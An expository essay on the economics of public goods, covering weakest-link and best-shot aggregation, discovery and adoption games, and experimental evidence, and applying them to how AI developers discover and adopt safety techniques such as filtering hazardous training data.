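# Public goods that one party discovers and every producer must adopt: the economic theory and its application to AI safety

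## Public goods and the rules by which contributions combine

Public goods, such as clean air and a low risk of war, are goods that everyone can use at once and that nobody can be kept from using. Economists have long asked why people who would all gain from these goods so often supply too little of them. The textbook answer assumes that the total supply is the sum of everyone's contributions, but contributions to many public goods combine differently. For some goods that protect against a danger, somebody must first discover a method, and one success is enough. Then every party whose conduct creates the danger must use the method, and a single refusal can spoil the protection for all.

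Methods for making AI models safer are a current example. One method is to remove dangerous text from a model's training data. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this with biology that might help someone make a weapon. A keyword search cleared more than 90% of documents, and a small classifier could then review the rest. The team trained models from scratch on the filtered data, then attacked them with up to 10,000 steps of further training on the missing subject. The models resisted this attack more than ten times as long as models with earlier safeguards. Filtering used less than 1% as much computing as training, and the team found no loss of ability on unrelated subjects. A filtered model could still use dangerous information given to it, so the method is only part of a defence. O'Brien and colleagues released their code and models, so no other developer has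 to repeat the discovery.

After one party discovers a safety method, each producer must still decide whether to use it. In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model, which anyone can download, run and alter. Moonshot had removed material on cyberattacks from the training data, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). On the company's test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the model scored 81.0%, against 90.5% for a similar version that kept the material. Moonshot thereby gave up some of a skill that also helps organisations find flaws in their own software. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that Moonshot gave a score of 85.7% for DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, a rival open model that an attacker can download instead.

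### What makes a good public

*Public Goods*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the standard definition of a public good as one that is non-rivalrous and non-excludable. A good is non-rivalrous if one person's use of it leaves as much for everyone else. It is non-excludable if nobody can stop others from benefiting. For example, when Bob pays for a streetlight, he cannot keep his neighbour Sally from walking home by its light. Fireworks, the example that Chin (2021) uses in *What Are Global Public Goods?*, have both properties for anyone who can see them.

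Goods can also have one property without the other. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) gives global examples. A satellite network is a club good because its owners can exclude people, even though an additional user leaves no less for the others. Ocean fish are a common good because anyone can catch them and each catch leaves fewer. An oil reserve is a private good because its owners can exclude people and using the oil leaves less of it, while a stable climate is a public good because neither is true of it.

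A safety technique can fall into more than one of these categories. Knowledge of the technique is always non-rivalrous, but its discoverer can keep it secret, which makes it a club good until somebody publishes it. Nobody can exclude others from the lower risk that results from its use. If a filter prevents an attack, even people who have never heard of it are safer.

Non-excludability encourages free-riding, which means enjoying a good while leaving others to pay for it. Suppose Bob and Sally can each put up one street lamp at a cost of 3, and every lamp is worth 2 to each of them. If both pay, each gets light worth 4 and comes out 1 ahead. But whatever Sally does, Bob saves 3 and loses only 2 by not paying, and the same is true for Sally, so neither puts up a lamp. This outcome is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which nobody can do better by changing only their own. It is the only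 equilibrium in this game, even though both neighbours would prefer to have two lamps. Blomquist and colleagues see the same problem among AI developers, since a company bears the whole cost of its safety measures but captures only part of the benefit.

When people choose one after another, we also need backward induction, which means working out the last choice first and then reasoning back to the earlier ones. Suppose Bob can put up a lamp for 3, but it gives light only once Sally connects it to her supply, and the light is worth 4 to him and 2 to her. If connecting it costs Sally 1, she will do it, and Bob, foreseeing this, will build the lamp. If connecting it costs her 3, she will refuse, so Bob won't build it, even though his own costs and benefits are the same as in the first case.

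### From the sum to the minimum and the maximum

*Weak links, good shots and other public good games* (Cornes and Hartley, 2007) starts from the standard model. Each person i divides an income between private spending and a contribution gᵢ, and the amount of the public good, G, is the sum of the contributions, as it was with Bob's and Sally's lamps. The aggregation rule, also called the social composition function or the aggregation technology, is the function that turns separate contributions into the amount everyone gets.

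In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer asked what happens when contributions combine by a rule other than a sum. Brooks's *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods* retells the example from which the theory grew. The people of Anarchia, a low-lying island, face a rising sea. Each of them can build a dyke along their own stretch of coast, but once the water tops the lowest dyke, it floods the whole island. Everyone's protection therefore equals the height of the lowest dyke, and any height above that is wasted. This is the weakest-link rule, under which the smallest contribution sets the amount of the good for everyone. The rule also applies to a convoy that sails at the speed of its slowest ship.

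Under Hirshleifer's other rule, the best-shot rule, the largest single contribution sets the amount everyone gets. If several teams look for a vaccine against the same disease and everyone can have the best one, the second-best adds nothing.

Take three contributions, of 1, 3 and 8:

| Aggregation rule | Formula | G for 1, 3 and 8 | Whose extra unit raises G? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | G = g₁ + g₂ + … + gₙ | 12 | anyone's |
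| Weakest-link | G = min(g₁, g₂, …, gₙ) | 1 | only that of the person who gives 1 |
| Best-shot | G = max(g₁, g₂, …, gₙ) | 8 | only that of the person who gives 8 |

The last column shows how the rules differ for anyone deciding how much to contribute. Free-riding is advantageous under the sum rule, and also under the best-shot rule as long as somebody else makes the large contribution. It fails under the weakest-link rule, because an islander who builds no dyke gets no protection from anyone else's. The dykes may still be low, however, because an islander who expects everyone else to build low ones has no reason to build a high one.

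The weakest-link rule applies to the two hacking scores in reverse. An attacker picks the model with the highest score, so safety depends on the developer that has held back least. If Moonshot's and DeepSeek's models were the only two available, and the score were a fair measure of danger, then Moonshot's filtering lowered the highest score available to an attacker from 90.5 to 85.7, which is the score of DeepSeek's model. The further cut in Moonshot's score, from 85.7 to 81.0, would protect people only if DeepSeek also lowered its model's score.

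Brooks objects that a cautious islander can build a dyke round their whole plot, including the side that faces the neighbour. Suppose Anarchia is a square that two owners share equally, so that each owner's coast is as long as two sides of the square and the boundary between them is as long as one. The cautious owner can then be safe by building three sides of dyke, whatever the other does. If the other owner later wants protection too, they need only build two more, for a total of five, whereas a single dyke round the island would have taken four. Cooperation therefore still saves money, but the careless owner no longer determines how safe the careful one is, so the weakest-link rule applies only where people cannot protect themselves separately.

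### The cases in between

Few real public goods follow the minimum or maximum rule exactly. A slightly low dyke may let in a little water without flooding the whole island, and a second vaccine may help patients whom the first one fails. When every contribution has some effect, economists call the rule weaker-link if the smallest matters most and better-shot if the largest does.

One way to write such a rule is to rank the contributions from smallest to largest, give each rank a weight, and add the weighted contributions, as Hirshleifer did in *From weakest-link to best-shot* (1985). The rule is a plain sum if every weight is 1, and the weakest-link rule if the smallest contribution has a weight of 1 and the rest have 0. With weights of 1, ½ and ¼, contributions of 1, 3 and 8 give 1 + 1.5 + 2 = 4.5, which lies between the minimum of 1 and the sum of 12.

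Cornes and Hartley use a formula that covers the better-shot side as well. It is the CES form, short for "constant elasticity of substitution":

G = (b₁g₁^r + b₂g₂^r + … + bₙgₙ^r)^(1/r)

The weights b₁ to bₙ are positive numbers that let some people's contributions count for more than others'. The exponent r, which can be any number except zero, determines how well one contribution can substitute for another. When r and all the weights equal 1, the formula gives the sum of the contributions.

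Now let r rise. For contributions of 1, 3 and 8 the formula gives 8.60 at r = 2 and 8.04 at r = 4. To see where this is heading, take the largest contribution outside the bracket:

G = 8 × ((1/8)^r + (3/8)^r + 1)^(1/r)

A fraction below 1 shrinks towards zero as its exponent grows, so the first two terms tend to zero, the bracket tends to 1, and G tends to 8. The CES form therefore becomes the best-shot rule as r rises to infinity.

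For negative r, take the smallest contribution outside instead:

G = 1 × (1 + 3^r + 8^r)^(1/r)

With r = −4, 3^r is 1/81 and 8^r is 1/4096. As r falls to minus infinity, these terms vanish and G tends to 1, the smallest contribution, so the CES form becomes the weakest-link rule. G is 0.69 at r = −1, 0.94 at r = −2 and 0.997 at r = −4. Both arguments work for any list of positive contributions. They also hold with unequal weights, because any fixed positive number raised to the power 1/r tends to 1 as r moves far from zero in either direction.

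Values of r below zero therefore describe weaker-link goods, and values above 1 describe better-shot goods. Even at moderate values of r, the effect of an addition depends heavily on who makes it. At r = −1, a small addition from the person who gives 1 raises G by 64 times as much as the same addition from the person who gives 8. At r = 2, the larger contributor's addition raises G by eight times as much as the same addition from the smaller contributor.

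The exponent r also affects how predictable the outcome is. Cornes and Hartley prove that, under ordinary assumptions about preferences, there is exactly one Nash equilibrium when r is below 1, while there can be several when it is above 1. The weakest-link rule, at the far end of the scale, has a range of equilibria.

### Discovery, then adoption

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the limit of what such models can do. Alignment means making a model's behaviour match what people intend. A safety technique is any method that makes serious harm less likely, whether it improves alignment or limits what a model knows or may do.

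A producer is a party whose own conduct can create the risk: with AI, a frontier developer or the state that governs it. Let there be n producers, say five. In the first stage, the discovery stage, each of them decides whether to pay F to find a safety technique. Write dᵢ = 1 for a producer that pays and dᵢ = 0 for one that does not. One success is enough for all, so the best-shot rule applies. In the second, the adoption stage, each producer decides whether to use the technique (aᵢ = 1) or not (aᵢ = 0). Using it has an adoption cost, c, which is whatever the producer gives up in money, speed or performance. Here the weakest-link rule applies. If every producer adopts, each of them gains the benefit B. What one producer gains, before costs, is then

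B × max(d₁, …, dₙ) × min(a₁, …, aₙ)

This product combines Hirshleifer's two rules. Cornes and Hartley analyse them in separate games, and multiplying them is the simplest way to put them in sequence. The product is a considerable simplification because it assumes that whoever pays F is sure to find the technique, that everyone then has access to it, and that nobody can adopt it partially.

Suppose one of the five producers pays F and all five adopt. The discoverer ends up with B − c − F and the other four with B − c each. If a second producer also paid F, it would waste the money. If one of the other four refuses to adopt, nobody receives B. The discoverer then loses c + F and the three other adopters lose c each, while the producer that refused only forgoes the B − c it could have had.

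A producer that must choose before it knows what the others will do therefore has to estimate the probability that all of them will adopt. This probability is its assurance, π, and it can be low even when each of the others looks reliable. If a producer thinks that each of the other four will adopt independently with probability 0.9, then π is 0.9⁴, or about 0.66, and adopting carries a roughly one-in-three risk of paying c for nothing.

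## The discovery stage: who pays when one success is enough for all

Suppose for now that all five producers are certain to use a safety technique once somebody has discovered it. Each then gains B − c, its benefit less its adoption cost, and the only open question is who will pay the discovery cost F. Let B − c be 8 and F be 4. A producer that expects nobody else to pay gains 4 by paying, while one that expects somebody else to pay gains 8 without paying. A second payment would be wasted, so the game has five equilibria in which exactly one producer pays. Each producer prefers the four in which another producer pays.

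### One contributor, but which one?

Cornes and Hartley solve a version in which contributors also decide how much to give. In their example, two people each have an income of 8 and spend whatever they don't contribute on themselves. Each person's utility, a measure of satisfaction, is x × G, where x is that person's private spending and G is the larger of the two contributions.

If a person expects the other to give nothing, giving g leaves 8 − g to spend, so utility is (8 − g) × g. This is highest at g = 4, where it equals 16. If the other person instead gives h, giving nothing leaves the whole income of 8 to spend and yields utility of 8h, which is more than 16 whenever h is above 2. The best reply is therefore to give 4 if the other gives less than 2, and to give nothing if the other gives more than 2. The two choices are equally good if the other gives exactly 2.

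The two contributions are best replies to each other only when one party gives 4 and the other gives 0. The contributor then gets a utility of 16 and the free-rider gets 32. They cannot both contribute in equilibrium, because at least one could keep the money without lowering G. Nor can they both hold back, since either would rather give 4 alone than have nothing.

The same reasoning applies to larger groups and unequal incomes. Each person has a preferred amount, the amount they would give if nobody else gave. Each also has a threshold, the smallest contribution from somebody else that they would accept rather than pay for their own preferred amount. When utility is x × G, the preferred amount is half of a person's income and the threshold is a quarter of it. Cornes and Hartley call a person "potentially active" if their preferred amount reaches everybody's threshold, so that nobody else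 wants to replace it with a larger one. They prove that there is exactly one equilibrium for each potentially active person, in which that person gives their preferred amount and everybody else gives nothing.

Inequality can therefore settle who pays. With incomes of 4 and 12, the poorer person would give 2 if alone, but the richer one would rather give 6 than accept anything below 3, so only the richer person is potentially active. In the single equilibrium, the richer person gives 6 and has a utility of 36, while the poorer person has a utility of 24. In the two-person game, who pays remains ambiguous until one income is more than twice the other, so a gift of income from one person to the other can also remove the ambiguity.

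In the producers' game F is a fixed price, so a producer is potentially active if its own gain, B − c, is larger than its own F. If only one producer meets this condition, everyone knows who will pay. When all five meet it, as they do with a gain of 8 and a cost of 4, the theory predicts that one of them will pay but not which one.

The theory also predicts a single contributor when the rule is close to best-shot. Cornes and Hartley show that, with utility x × G, a high enough exponent r in the CES formula gives the same equilibria as the pure best-shot rule, apart from ties. At lower values of r, several people may contribute in the same equilibrium. If r is at least 2, though, any smaller group of those contributors could also form an equilibrium by itself and would supply more of the good. Everyone except the last remaining contributor would prefer that person to supply all of it.

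### Too little

A lone contributor gives too little because they consider only their own gain. In the example with two incomes of 8, the contributor gives 4. If the two people instead put 4 each into a single contribution of 8, each would have 4 left to spend and a utility of 4 × 8 = 32. The free-rider's utility would stay at 32, and the contributor's would double.

Among the five producers, who face a fixed price, the same failure means that nobody pays at all. If F were 10, no producer would pay it for a gain of 8, although the five together would gain 40. Nobody pays whenever F lies between B − c and n × (B − c), a range that widens with each additional producer. Independent producers will therefore miss the most expensive discoveries that are still worth making.

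### Too late

When F is 4, each producer would pay if no other would, but each hopes another will. Suppose they all choose once, simultaneously, with no reason to expect any particular producer to pay. There is an equilibrium in which each pays with the same probability. For a producer to be indifferent, the 4 it gets by paying must equal 8 times the chance that at least one of the other four pays, so that chance must be one half. Each producer therefore declines to pay with probability 0.84, since 0.84⁴ is about 0.5, and the probability that all five decline is 0.84⁵, or about 0.42. With only two producers, the probability that both decline is 0.25. Game theorists call this the volunteer's dilemma, and in this equilibrium a larger group is more likely to have nobody pay.

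In practice a producer that holds back today can still pay next year, so an apparent failure to discover may only be a delay. *Dragon-slaying and ballroom dancing* (Bliss and Nalebuff, 1984) models this waiting. In its example, everyone wants a dragon dead, one slayer is enough, and each person knows their own cost of fighting it but not the others'. Anyone can act at any moment, and everyone loses while they wait. In equilibrium the person with the lowest cost acts first.

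The producer with the lowest cost F is the least patient, for two reasons. Waiting delays its net gain of 8 − F, and the loss from that delay is larger when F is low. Waiting also gives it a chance to save F if another producer pays first, but that saving is smaller when F is low. If producers also differ in their benefits, the one with the lowest cost relative to its benefit moves first.

Some invented numbers give an idea of how long the delay can be. Let each producer's F be equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 8, and let future gains lose value at 10% a year. As time passes without a discovery, everyone can infer that no producer has a very low cost. When the wait has reached the producers with cost F, the costs of those still waiting are spread evenly between F and 8. The chance that a given rival's cost lies in the next small slice, dF, is then dF/(8 − F), and there are four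 rivals. If the wait takes a time dT to pass through that slice, a producer with cost F is indifferent between paying and waiting when

0.1 × (8 − F) × dT = F × 4 × dF/(8 − F)

The left side is the loss from delay and the right side is the expected saving. Adding up the slices from zero gives the number of years that a producer with cost F will wait:

T(F) = 40 × [F/(8 − F) + ln(1 − F/8)]

A producer with a cost of 1 waits about four and a half months before it pays. With a cost of 2 it waits about 22 months, and with a cost of 4 it waits more than twelve years. On average, the first of the five producers pays after two years.

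With two producers instead of five, the average delay in this example is five years. The larger group is quicker because it is more likely to include a producer with a very low cost, even though each member waits longer at any given cost. It loses that advantage if all the producers have the same cost and know it. If that cost is F = 4 and each producer is equally likely to give in at any moment, the average delay is eight years for five producers and five years for two. Whether additional producers speed up a discovery depends on how much their costs differ.

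The two failures also have different remedies. Naming one producer to do the work would end the waiting when F is 4, but would not help when F is 10, because that producer would still lose by paying.

### When an attempt can fail

So far we have assumed that paying F guarantees the discovery. Research is seldom that reliable, and the case for having only one payer is much weaker when that payer may fail. If each of k attempts independently succeeds with probability p, then all of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k, and at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k.

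The following example is not from a published model. Five producers can each make one attempt at the discovery. An attempt costs 1 and succeeds with probability 0.3. If any attempt succeeds, every producer gains 8, for a total of 40.

| Attempts | Chance of at least one success | Rise due to the last attempt | Worth to the producer making it | Worth to all five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.300 | 0.300 | 2.40 | 12.00 |
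| 2 | 0.510 | 0.210 | 1.68 | 8.40 |
| 3 | 0.657 | 0.147 | 1.18 | 5.88 |
| 4 | 0.760 | 0.103 | 0.82 | 4.12 |
| 5 | 0.832 | 0.072 | 0.58 | 2.88 |

A producer makes an attempt if the attempt is worth more to that producer than its cost of 1. This is true of the third attempt but not the fourth, so exactly three producers try in equilibrium. For the group, even the fifth attempt is worth nearly three times its cost. If all five tried, the chance of failure would fall from 34% to 17%, and the group's expected gain after costs would rise from 23.3 to 28.3.

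The second attempt is no longer wasted, because it can succeed when the first one fails, which adds 21 percentage points to the chance of success. Some duplication still occurs, since five attempts produce 1.5 successes on average and only one is useful, but nobody can tell beforehand which attempts will be unnecessary. Free-riding leads to too few attempts, while duplication comes from too many. In this example, the group loses more from the two attempts that nobody makes than it would from the occasional repeated success.

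The argument relies on the attempts being independent. If all five producers tested the same idea, they might all succeed or all fail, and the chance of success would stay at 0.3 however many tried. Additional teams are useful to the extent that they try different things.

Urgency also matters. If the discovery can wait, the producers can try one after another and stop at the first success. Five possible attempts would still give an 83% chance of success, but at an average cost of 2.77 instead of 5. But not all five producers would be willing to take a turn. Suppose they decide in a fixed order, each seeing what has happened before. If nobody has succeeded, the last producer will try, since an attempt is then worth 2.40 to it. The fourth still gains 1.68 by trying, even though it knows the fifth will try if needed, and the third gains 1.18. The second would gain only 0.82, less than the attempt's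 cost of 1, so it passes, and the first passes for the same reason. Three producers are again willing to try, but now the order determines which three, and the first two leave the work to them.

### When a second success has value

In *Transnational public goods*, Arce and Sandler (2001) analyse better-shot goods and give the two polio vaccines as an example. Jonas Salk's vaccine used inactivated virus, and Albert Sabin's was taken by mouth. The second-best vaccine, whichever of the two it was, brought additional benefits.

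To see how this changes the game, they let two players contribute 0, 1 or 2 units each, at a cost of 2 per unit. One unit from one player is worth 4 to each of them, and two units from the same player are worth 7. If the other player then adds one unit, the benefit to each rises to 9, and a further unit raises it to 10. After costs, the payoffs to player 1 and player 2, in that order, are:

| | Player 2 gives 0 | Player 2 gives 1 | Player 2 gives 2 |
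|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 gives 0** | 0, 0 | 4, 2 | 7, 3 |
| **Player 1 gives 1** | 2, 4 | 4, 4 | 7, 5 |
| **Player 1 gives 2** | 3, 7 | 5, 7 | 6, 6 |

There are four equilibria. In two, one player gives 2 and the other gives nothing, as under the best-shot rule. In the other two, one player gives 2 and the other gives 1, which Arce and Sandler call easy-riding. The larger contributor's payoff is 5 if the partner easy-rides and 3 if the partner free-rides, while the partner's payoff is 7 either way.

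The partner, who is the easy rider, gets 7 whether or not it contributes the extra unit, because the unit costs it 2 and brings it a benefit of exactly 2. If the cost were slightly higher, only the free-riding equilibria would remain, and if it were slightly lower, only the easy-riding ones would. A second success can therefore bring in a second contributor, but only if its value to that contributor alone covers the cost. The second contributor does not take into account the additional 2 that the larger contributor receives, so spending may still be too low.

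The players must also settle who gives 2 and who gives 1. Arce and Sandler suggest that an institution can help by sending a signal that both players base their choices on. For example, a public coin toss between the two easy-riding equilibria would give each player an average payoff of 6 and avoid a stand-off.

### What people do in experiments

In *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) tested the sum, weakest-link and best-shot rules with human players. Theory predicts that people free-ride least under the weakest-link rule and most under the best-shot rule. When players moved one after the other, the results strongly confirmed the predictions for all three rules. When they chose at the same time, by sealed bid, they got only part of the way to the theoretical ideal.

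When players in the best-shot game take turns, theory predicts that the second player will pay alone. The first player states a contribution, and the second sees it before choosing. If the first gives nothing, the second does best to pay, so the first, knowing this, gives nothing. Duffy and Feltovich report in *Does observation of others affect learning in strategic environments?* that Harrison and Hirshleifer's players largely behaved this way, although nobody had explicitly told them that both players faced the same payoffs.

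Prasnikar and Roth (1992), in *Considerations of Fairness and Strategy*, repeated the game and ran a version in which both players did know this. Roth and Erev (1995), in *Learning in Extensive-Form Games*, later described the design and results. The first unit of the public good paid each player $1.00, the second $0.95, the third $0.90, and so on, and every unit cost its provider $0.82. A player paying alone should therefore stop after four units, which are worth $3.70 and cost $3.28. Under backward induction, the first player provides nothing and earns $3.70, while the second provides all four units and earns $0.42.

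Each person played ten rounds in the same role, each against a different opponent. By the tenth round, the most common outcome in both versions was the predicted one, in which the first player gave nothing and the second gave four units. When players knew that their payoffs were the same, every first player had learned before the tenth round to give nothing. Play in the other version moved in the same direction, but more slowly.

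Even if the players had behaved exactly as the theory predicts, they would have missed out on much of the money available. Each unit benefits both players, so another unit raises their joint earnings as long as twice its value exceeds its $0.82 cost. This holds up to the twelfth unit, which is worth $0.45 to each player. Twelve units would have earned the pair $7.56 after costs, compared with $4.12 for the four units the theory predicts.

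It is surprising that people accept such an unequal division, because in the ultimatum game they often refuse to. In that game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and if the other rejects the proposal, both get nothing. Theory predicts that the proposer will take almost everything, yet proposers often offer about half, and responders often reject very low offers. Prasnikar and Roth explain the difference by what players earn when they depart from the prediction. A proposer who offers more than the minimum earns more on average, because fewer responders refuse. In the best-shot game, a first player who provides two units gives the second player a reason to provide none, and earns 31 cents instead of $3.70.

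Andreoni, Brown and Vesterlund (2002) tested this explanation in *What Makes an Allocation Fair?*, using players with unequal returns. "Red" players gained slightly more from the public good than "Blue" players. At 10 cents a unit, a Red acting alone would buy nine units and a Blue eight. The researchers assigned 126 students to one of three games and had them play 14 rounds with changing partners. In the first game, the players' contributions were added together and both players chose at the same time. In the second, contributions were also added together, but Red moved first. The third was a best-shot game in which Red also moved first.

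Theory predicts very unequal outcomes in all three. When both choose at once, Red should buy nine units and earn $0.35 while Blue buys none and earns $1.25. When Red moves first, under either rule, Red should buy none and earn $1.14, leaving Blue to buy eight and earn $0.35. In the last five rounds, the share of pairs that reached the predicted outcome was:

| Game | Pairs at the predicted outcome |
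|---|---|
| Sum, both choose at once | 1% |
| Sum, Red first | 17% |
| Best-shot, Red first | 61% |

In all three games, the more the predicted free-rider gives, the less reason the other player has to contribute. Prasnikar and Roth's explanation would therefore lead us to expect similar behaviour in all three, but behaviour differed. Andreoni and colleagues conclude that people depart from a lopsided equilibrium when some other outcome is both fairer and better for the player who is losing out. Four units from Red save Blue from buying four under the sum rule, but they save Blue nothing under the best-shot rule if Blue is going to buy eight anyway. Because the players cannot share the work under the best-shot rule, fairness has less influence on what they do. This explanation fits the data better, and it suggests that goodwill among producers will do less for discovery than for goods to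 which everybody can add a little.

Red valued the good more than Blue did but, by moving first, could leave Blue to pay for it, and the predicted supply fell from nine units to eight. In Bliss and Nalebuff's waiting game, the player with the lowest cost relative to benefit pays instead. The difference is that Red's refusal was final, since the rules allowed each player only one move. A producer that announces it will do no safety research can change its mind a year later, and the others know it, so its announcement is less credible than Red's decision to contribute nothing.

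People also needed practice to reach these outcomes. Over all 14 rounds of the best-shot game, first players gave an average of 2.36 units, and only 10 of the 21 gave nothing in all of the last five rounds. Duffy and Feltovich let some players see the choices and earnings of one other pair after each round. These first players came only slightly closer to giving nothing than those who learned only from their own play, and the difference was not statistically significant. Producers discover a particular technique only once, so the early rounds, when both players sometimes paid for the same thing, may be a better guide to their behaviour than the later ones.

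## The adoption stage: how the least careful producer sets the result

Suppose somebody has now paid F and published the technique. The five producers must still use it, and the one that uses it least determines how much protection all five get.

### Why everyone matches the lowest contribution

The first case is adoption that can vary by degree, such as how much of its training data a producer filters. Each of the five producers has an income of 12 and a utility of x × G, as in the best-shot examples, but G is now the smallest of the five contributions. If a producer knew the other four would match its contribution, it would choose g to maximize (12 − g) × g. Its preferred level is therefore g = 6, which gives a utility of 36.

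If a producer expects the lowest contribution among the other four to be 4, its best reply is also to give 4, which yields a utility of 8 × 4 = 32. Giving 5 would leave G at 4 and reduce its utility to 28, while giving 3 would lower G to 3 and reduce its utility to 27. The producer would match the others' lowest contribution up to 6, and would give 6 if they all gave more.

Any common level from 0 to 6 is therefore an equilibrium. Cornes and Hartley prove that contributions form an equilibrium exactly when everyone gives the same amount and that amount is no higher than the lowest preferred level. Contributions must be equal because anyone giving more than the minimum could save money by giving less, without lowering G. If the common amount were above someone's preferred level, that person would cut back.

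All five producers rank these equilibria in the same order. Each has a utility of 0 if everyone gives nothing, 20 if everyone gives 2, 32 if everyone gives 4 and 36 if everyone gives 6. If one producer had an income of only 4, it would prefer a level of 2, and the group could not sustain anything higher. The other four would then get a utility of at most 20.

In a weakest-link game, a player who expects the other to contribute wants to contribute too. In a textbook example that Brooks reproduces, two players can each contribute at a cost of 1, and each receives 2 if both do, for a net gain of 1. If only one contributes, that player loses 1 and the other gets nothing. The game that kept Bob and Sally from putting up street lamps was instead a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by not contributing, whatever the other does.

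In the weakest-link game, both players contributing is an equilibrium, and so is neither contributing. Game theorists call this a coordination problem because the players need a shared expectation, and once they have it, neither is tempted to cheat. Sally does best to keep a promise to pay as long as she thinks Bob will keep his, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma she would gain by breaking it.

### Which level to expect

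With so many equilibria, the theory can't predict what people will do without a further argument. Hirshleifer picked the highest equilibrium, which is 6 in our example. The reason, according to the textbook that Brooks cites, is that if players are going to match each other anyway, it seems sensible to match at the level that is best for everyone.

Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, reaches the same answer for players who move one after another. The last player will match the lowest earlier contribution, up to its own preferred level. The player before it knows this and can do the same, and so on back to the first, who can safely contribute 6. This works only if each player can see the earlier contributions and nobody can reverse a decision later.

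Cornes and Hartley arrive at a much lower level by treating the weakest-link rule as the limit of weaker-link rules. The CES formula with a negative exponent r describes weaker-link goods and has a single equilibrium. Suppose utility is xᵃ × G, where a higher a means that a person cares more about private spending, and n people with the same income w each give g. If all n raised their contributions by one unit, the minimum would rise by one unit, and by symmetry each person's small addition accounts for 1/n of that rise. The effect of an individual addition in the CES formula approaches this share as r falls to minus infinity.

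Moving one unit from private spending to the public good reduces utility by a proportion a/(w − g) and raises it by a proportion (1/n)/g. The two are equal when

g = w/(an + 1)

A person who sets the level for everyone gets the whole unit instead of 1/n of it, which gives Hirshleifer's level:

g = w/(a + 1)

With w = 12 and a = 1, Hirshleifer's level is 6 for a group of any size. Cornes and Hartley's limit is 4 for two people and 2 for five, and it approaches zero as the group grows. This limit equals what each person would give if the contributions were added together, so the ordinary incentive to free-ride remains in the limit, although it disappears under the exact minimum rule.

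This is a serious objection to Hirshleifer's optimism, since few real goods follow the minimum rule exactly. But the incentive to cut back becomes very weak as a good gets close to that rule. If r is −100 and the other four people each give 5, the fifth can gain only about 0.6% in utility by giving less. People may not notice such a small gain, or may not think it worth upsetting an arrangement that works. Neither argument is enough to establish what actual groups do, so economists turned to experiments.

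### How much trust adoption takes

For many techniques, the main decision is whether to adopt. Let B be 10 and c be 2, which gives the net gain of 8 used in the discovery stage. If all five producers adopt, each gains 8. If any refuses, each adopter loses 2. The game has two equilibria in which nobody randomises, one where all five adopt and one where none does.

A producer with assurance π has an expected gain of 10π − 2 from adopting, so it adopts if π is at least c/B, or 0.2. Adoption can therefore be worthwhile even if it will probably fail. But π is the probability that all the other producers adopt, so it can be low even when each of them is likely to. If each adopts independently with probability p, π equals p^(n − 1).

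For π to reach 0.2, p must be at least 0.67 with five producers and 0.92 with twenty. The producer that trusted each of the other four with probability 0.9, and so had a π of 0.66, has an expected gain of 4.6 from adopting. In a group of twenty, the same trust gives a π of only 0.14 and an expected loss of 0.6, so the producer will refuse. At this level of trust, adoption is worthwhile in groups of up to sixteen.

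The number of producers matters less if their decisions depend on the same thing. If all the others will adopt as long as the technique passes a public test, and the chance of passing is 0.7, then π is 0.7 whether there are four others or nineteen. A higher adoption cost raises the π required for adoption. At c = 6, π must be at least 0.6, so if decisions are independent, even in a group of five each of the others must be reliable with probability of at least 0.88.

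### Three reasons to refuse

Besides low assurance, a producer might refuse because it cannot afford the technique or because it has more to lose than to gain from adopting it. In each case below, the producer would receive a benefit of 10 if everyone adopted.

| Producer | Its situation | If it were certain that all the others would adopt |
|---|---|---|
| Doubtful | c = 2, π = 0.1 | It would adopt |
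| Short of funds | c = 2, but it has only 1 to spend | It would want to adopt but could not |
| Unwilling | c = 12 | It would still refuse |

Reassurance works only for the doubtful producer. A producer that is short of funds needs a loan or a cheaper version of the technique. An unwilling producer needs somebody to lower its cost of adopting, raise its benefit or pay it to adopt.

Unwilling producers can be hard to tell apart from doubtful ones, because one unwilling producer gives all the others good reason to doubt. If four producers know that the fifth has a cost of 12 and so will not adopt, their assurance is zero and they are right to refuse. An observer would see five refusals, four of them due to doubt, but a campaign to build trust would achieve nothing until the fifth producer's costs or benefits changed.

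When adoption can vary by degree, an unwilling producer may settle for a low level instead of refusing. Varian studies a computer system that works with probability P, which rises with the lowest effort anyone makes. Each person gains v if the system works and loses c for each unit of effort they make. The person with the lowest ratio of v to c prefers the lowest level of effort, and so sets the highest level the group can sustain.

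Suppose the system works with probability P = 1 − e^(−x), where x is the lowest effort any producer makes. A producer with benefit v and cost c per unit of effort wants P to be 1 − c/v. If all five producers have v = 10, four have c = 1 and the fifth has c = 5, the four want P to be 0.9 but the fifth prefers 0.5, so 0.5 is the best equilibrium. The combined benefit is 50 and the combined cost per unit of effort is 9, so the total gain is highest at P = 1 − 9/50 = 0.82. Raising P from 0.5 to 0.82 would make each of the four better off by about 2.2 and the fifth worse off by about 1.9, so the four could easily compensate the fifth.

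Varian also finds that a weakest-link system becomes less reliable as it gains members whose costs differ, because a larger group is more likely to include someone with a higher cost. If everyone has the same costs and benefits, additional members do no harm in the best equilibrium. To correct insufficient effort, Varian proposes a legal standard of care, set at the level best for the group. Anyone who falls short must pay for the others' losses if the system fails. The penalty gives even a high-cost member a reason to comply, and publishing the standard helps members choose among the equilibria because each knows what to expect from the rest.

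### When costs are private

So far every producer has known the others' costs. Suppose instead that each producer knows only its own c, and that each c is independently and equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 12. B is still 10. A producer with a cost above 10 will never adopt, so each producer adopts with probability at most 5/6. In a group of five, the probability π that all four others adopt is therefore at most (5/6)⁴, or about 0.48.

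A producer with a cost above 4.8 will therefore refuse as well. Each producer then adopts with probability 0.40 at most, which limits π to 0.026, so anyone with a cost above 0.26 will also refuse. Repeating the argument rules out everyone whose cost is above zero. Yet there is a 0.40 chance that all five costs are below 10, in which case the producers would gain from adopting together. They fail to do so only because they can't see one another's costs.

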